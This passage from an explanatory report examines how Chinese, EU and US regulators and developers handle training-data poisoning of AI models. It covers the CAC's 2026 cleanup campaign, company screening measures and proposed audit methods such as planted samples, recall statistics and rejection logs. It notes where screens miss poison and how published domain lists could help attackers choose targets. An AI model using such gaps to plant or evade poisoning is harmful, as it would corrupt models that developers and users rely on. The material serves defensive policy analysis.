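The most visible enforcement so far is the campaign the CAC launched on 30 April 2026, the second of its kind in two years. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) lists data poisoning among the newly added risks. Xinhua reported that officials would also check whether companies had registered their models, how they reviewed safety and how secure their training datasets were.

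The campaign had two phases over four months. The first dealt with problems in AI services and the companies behind them, including unregistered models, weak safety filters, data poisoning and missing labels on AI-generated content. The second dealt mainly with how people used AI, including for disinformation, violent or vulgar videos, impersonation, content harmful to children and fake accounts. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported the results of the first phase on 6 July and those of the second on 2 September.

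| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI products, websites and apps dealt with | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts dealt with | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| AI goods withdrawn from sale | Over 1,300 | Not given |
| Open datasets taken down | 9 | Not given |

These totals cover violations of every kind and don't count poisoning cases separately. Even the nine datasets may have been counted for other violations, such as containing pornography or personal information. The totals show a large enforcement effort, but not how common poisoning is or whether the campaign reduced it.

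Local reports add that officials in Zhejiang province ordered improvements covering training-data safety and poisoning. Their examples were better analysis of meaning and frequent regression tests, which repeat the same checks after every change to a system. Such tests could reveal that a model's answers had changed, but they would probably miss a backdoor for the same reason that an accuracy test does.

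The Cyberspace Administration of China described seven groups of cases in September, none of them about poisoning. The closest involved accounts promoting software that runs social media profiles automatically, including their comments and interactions. Such software could also plant comments for crawlers to collect, but the regulator objected to it because it produced masses of repetitive, low-quality posts.

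### What the companies said to be doing

In July the regulator praised measures by five companies. Only DeepSeek's anomaly detection clearly concerned training data.

The other measures mostly screen what users upload, request or receive. Alibaba improved its digital fingerprint matching and keyword blocking to identify illegal content more accurately. Fingerprint matching finds copies of previously identified material, and keyword blocking finds listed words. Both could also be used on training data, but they would miss a newly written poisoned page that avoided the blocked words.

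Zhipu built a model that reviews text, images and other media and cross-checks difficult cases, such as conversations in which a user starts with innocent questions and works towards a forbidden one. That example concerns how people use a model, not the web pages in its training data. MiniMax blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software, and Huawei added checks to its app store on whether AI services have registered and label their content.

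A company could moderate content well and still train on poisoned data, because moderation screens for material that is harmful in itself. Screening for poison means finding samples that change a model's behaviour, and these may be inoffensive. The two overlap when the poison contains illegal or abusive text, or when a hidden behaviour produces output that a moderation filter recognises.

In its September statement, the regulator again mentioned training data, saying that the AI services Doubao (ByteDance), Yuanbao (Tencent), Qianwen (Alibaba) and Ernie (Baidu) strictly check the content of their raw training text. This sounds more like the filtering for illegal content that GB/T 45654 already required than a new defence against poisoning. The regulator said the purpose was to prevent illegal information "at the source", and in the same sentence mentioned limits on the models' output and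 labels on AI-generated content.

DeepSeek's measure is the more interesting one because its stated purpose, stopping malicious samples, matches the threat. But the regulator did not describe the method or say whether the detector covers all the web text or only smaller fine-tuning sets. It also did not say when DeepSeek started using the detector, which matters because models trained before then would not have been protected.

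The regulator did not give a recall or false-positive rate, describe the poison DeepSeek had used to test its detector, or mention any test by outsiders. Its statement is decent evidence that DeepSeek has told the authorities it uses some form of anomaly detection, but very weak evidence that an attacker would fail. The regulator also had its own reasons to present the campaign as a success.

### What American and European developers disclose

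Western developers generally publish longer documents, but these don't include the missing figures either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes filters that maintain data quality, reduce personal information and keep out harmful content such as sexual material involving minors. Google's model cards for Gemini mention removing duplicates and filtering for safety and quality. These ordinary preprocessing steps catch some poison by accident, but neither company reports in these cards what share of deliberately poisoned samples its filters catch.

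The EU's public summaries are more informative about sources. In the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets, the types and approximate amounts of data, and the web domains that supplied the most text. They also describe how they removed illegal content. The template has no required entry for poisoning, so a developer can complete it without mentioning the subject.

The domain list could still help with security. Outsiders can check it for expired domains or sites known to publish propaganda, and warn the developer. But attackers can use the same list to choose which sites to target. Since the list covers only the largest sources, it would probably not include a small site with a few hundred poisoned pages.

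The security frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published mainly address dangerous capabilities and the theft of model weights, rather than training-data poisoning. Protecting the weights prevents some model poisoning, since a thief who can copy a file can often alter it too, but it does not prevent poisoning through text that the developer itself collects.

The most useful disclosures come from developers who publish the data itself. The Allen Institute for AI releases the text used to train its Olmo models and the software that filtered it, and the Swiss universities behind the Apertus model have done much the same. Outsiders can run their own poisoned samples through the Olmo filters instead of relying on the developer's claims about how well they work. Graf and colleagues did this to measure how often planted comments survived filtering.

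### How a regulator could check a claim

A regulator could test a screen directly by planting samples. It would prepare harmless imitations of poison, mix them into the incoming data and keep a secret list of their fingerprints, so that the developer could remove any that got through before training. If the screen caught all of 300 planted samples, the regulator could be 95% confident of a recall of at least 99% for that kind of poison, because a screen with a lower recall would catch all 300 less than about

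0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

of the time. Showing a recall of 99.9% would take about 3,000 samples. These are manageable numbers even for a small agency.

The regulator would also need ordinary samples for comparison. Suppose that it puts 10,000 imitation poisoned pages on the web, that a developer's crawler collects them all, and that the usual filters keep 3.8% of pages, as they did for Olmo 3. Without a special screen, about 380 of the planted pages would reach the training set. If only 76 do, the developer could report that it had kept out more than 99% of the poison. But comparable clean pages would also have disappeared at a rate of 96.2%, and the screen's own recall is

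1 − 76/380 = 80%.

Any such result holds only for the kinds of poison in the test. A developer who knew them in advance could tune its screen to catch them. The regulator should therefore change the samples every time and include some that contain no false statements or strange words. It should also measure false alarms, because a screen could achieve high recall by discarding half of all the data.

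A log of removed data would need little storage. For each rejected document, a developer could record the address, the date, a fingerprint, the version of the screen and the reason for rejection. If a screen flagged 0.1% of the Olmo 3 pool, the log would have 9.7 million entries and, at 100 bytes each, take up less than a gigabyte. An auditor could read a random sample of the rejected documents to estimate how many were clean, or rerun the screen to see whether it gives the same results.

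A log shows that a screen ran and removed something, but it can't be used to calculate what share of the poison the screen caught, because it doesn't include the poison that the screen missed. Auditors would have to search the accepted data too, ideally with methods that the developer had not used.

Regulators would also want to know that the accepted data was the data the model learned from. Before training, the developer could give the regulator a fingerprint of the complete list of documents, so that any later change to the list could be detected. An auditor could then choose a short stretch of the training run, repeat it from a saved version of the model with the listed documents, and compare the resulting weights. Repeating a thousandth of the run would take about a thousandth of the original computing. On large clusters of processors, repeated runs normally produce slightly different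 weights, so the auditor would need to know how much variation to expect.

Regulators already have some of the necessary powers. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system and to keep relevant data and documents. It can also appoint outside auditors, inspect premises and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. These powers cover AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Separate articles of the EU AI Act cover document requests and evaluations for the models themselves.

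But the AI Office can use them only to check compliance with the Act, and the explicit duty on poisoning does not apply yet. In China, Article 19 of the Interim Measures would let inspectors ask DeepSeek how its detector works today. The CAC may have asked, but neither of its statements mentions such a request.

### Why developers keep screening secret

Companies have a good reason to keep the details of a screen secret, since publishing them would help attackers adapt to it. Even recall figures can help attackers if the developer breaks them down by type of poison, because they show which types the screen misses most often. But a company could give the details to a regulator in confidence, and it could disclose whether anyone independent has tested the screen without revealing its rules.

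Competition is another reason for companies to keep their full logs of accepted and rejected pages private. The choice and mixture of training data strongly affect a model's quality, and a rival could learn a great deal about both from such a log. Auditors could protect most of this information by working on the developer's own computers and taking no data away. The EU's amendments also require the AI Office to respect business secrets when it gives companies access to its files.

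Legal risk is a third reason, though developers say less about it. A list of everything a model learned from would help authors and publishers find their own work in it and sue. People claiming compensation could use records of a screen's failures against the developer, although under the new European directive refusing to disclose evidence could be worse. Some removed data contains personal information or illegal images that a company should not share or keep for longer than necessary. In those cases the log could contain the document's fingerprint and the reason for removal, but not the document itself.
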